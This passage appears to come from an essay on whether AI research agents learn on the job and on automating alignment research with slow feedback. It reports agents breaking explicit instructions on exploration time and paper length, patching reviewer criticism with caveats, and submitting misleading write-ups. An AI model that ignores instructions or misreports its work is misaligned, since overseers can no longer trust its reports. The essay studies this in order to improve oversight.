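Neither study gave an agent a second project, so neither measured how fast the agents would improve, and both are only indirect evidence about on-the-job learning. In the model's terms, they measured *a* on the first project and found it well below 1 for this kind of work.

Some of what went wrong looks like inexperience. Researchers learn what counts as enough evidence by having papers rejected over many years, and how much they can do in a week by missing deadlines. An agent with records of twenty earlier projects might have known that six days was plenty of time to start again.

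But the agents also ignored information they already had. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They also broke explicit instructions on how long to explore and how long the paper could be, and they would have ignored a note from an earlier project too.

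Epoch AI's follow-up tests support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in a separate test Fable 5 received its full text. None of the three matched the original result, so information about the method clearly was not enough, even though a published paper is about as good a note as one researcher can leave another. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments. An experienced engineer might have suspected a bug and kept going, so a lack of practice could still be part of the explanation.

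The failures therefore seem to come mostly from weak judgment about what to do next. This counts against the view that better notes will soon be enough for research. It is also a problem for Patel's original view, because an agent that responds to a bad review by adding a caveat would probably learn little from a year of bad reviews. It is unclear whether training can improve this judgment before deployment or whether models need real projects to learn it. A direct test would give two groups of agents a series of such questions, let one group keep the expert reviews between projects while the other started each project afresh, and check whether the first group's tenth papers were better.

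### Alignment research with slow feedback

Some alignment research has a usable score, and the studies by Wen, Chen and their colleagues suggest that *a* is already high for this work. Each model release should raise it further, so it matters little that instances don't learn on the job.

Other questions have no such score, for example whether a test for deception would still work on a more capable model. For these questions, the Kirgis results suggest that a is below 1. Releases may also add less, because a developer can't easily train for judgments it can't check. Schulman argued that deciding what people want from a model will be the last work left to humans, and that developers already need large teams for it.

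Slow feedback makes the problem worse. Suppose a team finishes one project a month but learns only a year later whether each result held up. After 24 projects, it has learned from only 12, so its productivity is 2.2 instead of 2.8. A thousand AI instances could run a thousand projects in January, but they would also wait a year to learn whether the results held up. By then, at the 2026 pace, about six new versions of Opus would have come out, and the model that chose the experiments might no longer be available.

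The reasons behind an AI agent's decisions would survive only in writing, so agents should record, before each experiment, what they expect, why, and what result would change their minds. People find it hard to explain good judgment, but they can measure it by checking predictions against results, and so can agents. A developer could later train on these records. There might be only hundreds a year, compared with the millions of examples that coding provides, so Patel's point about learning from scarce data applies here.

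Human experience is still valuable for checking the results. Owen and Bye had to check everything the agents submitted because the write-ups were misleading. If checking an AI project takes a fifth of the human hours of a human team's first project, the workforce can finish at most five times as many projects per human hour, however fast the agents are. If checking follows a 90% curve, the hundredth check takes half as long as the first, and the limit rises to ten times as many. A laboratory that replaces its junior researchers with AI instances gives up some of this gain, because it stops training the people who would later do the checking.

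There would be little time for any of this learning on Christiano's timeline. According to Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the period of rapid progress. If that period lasts a year, a result that takes a year to confirm will come too late to correct anyone's judgment. Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A pause would also give slow experiments time to finish.
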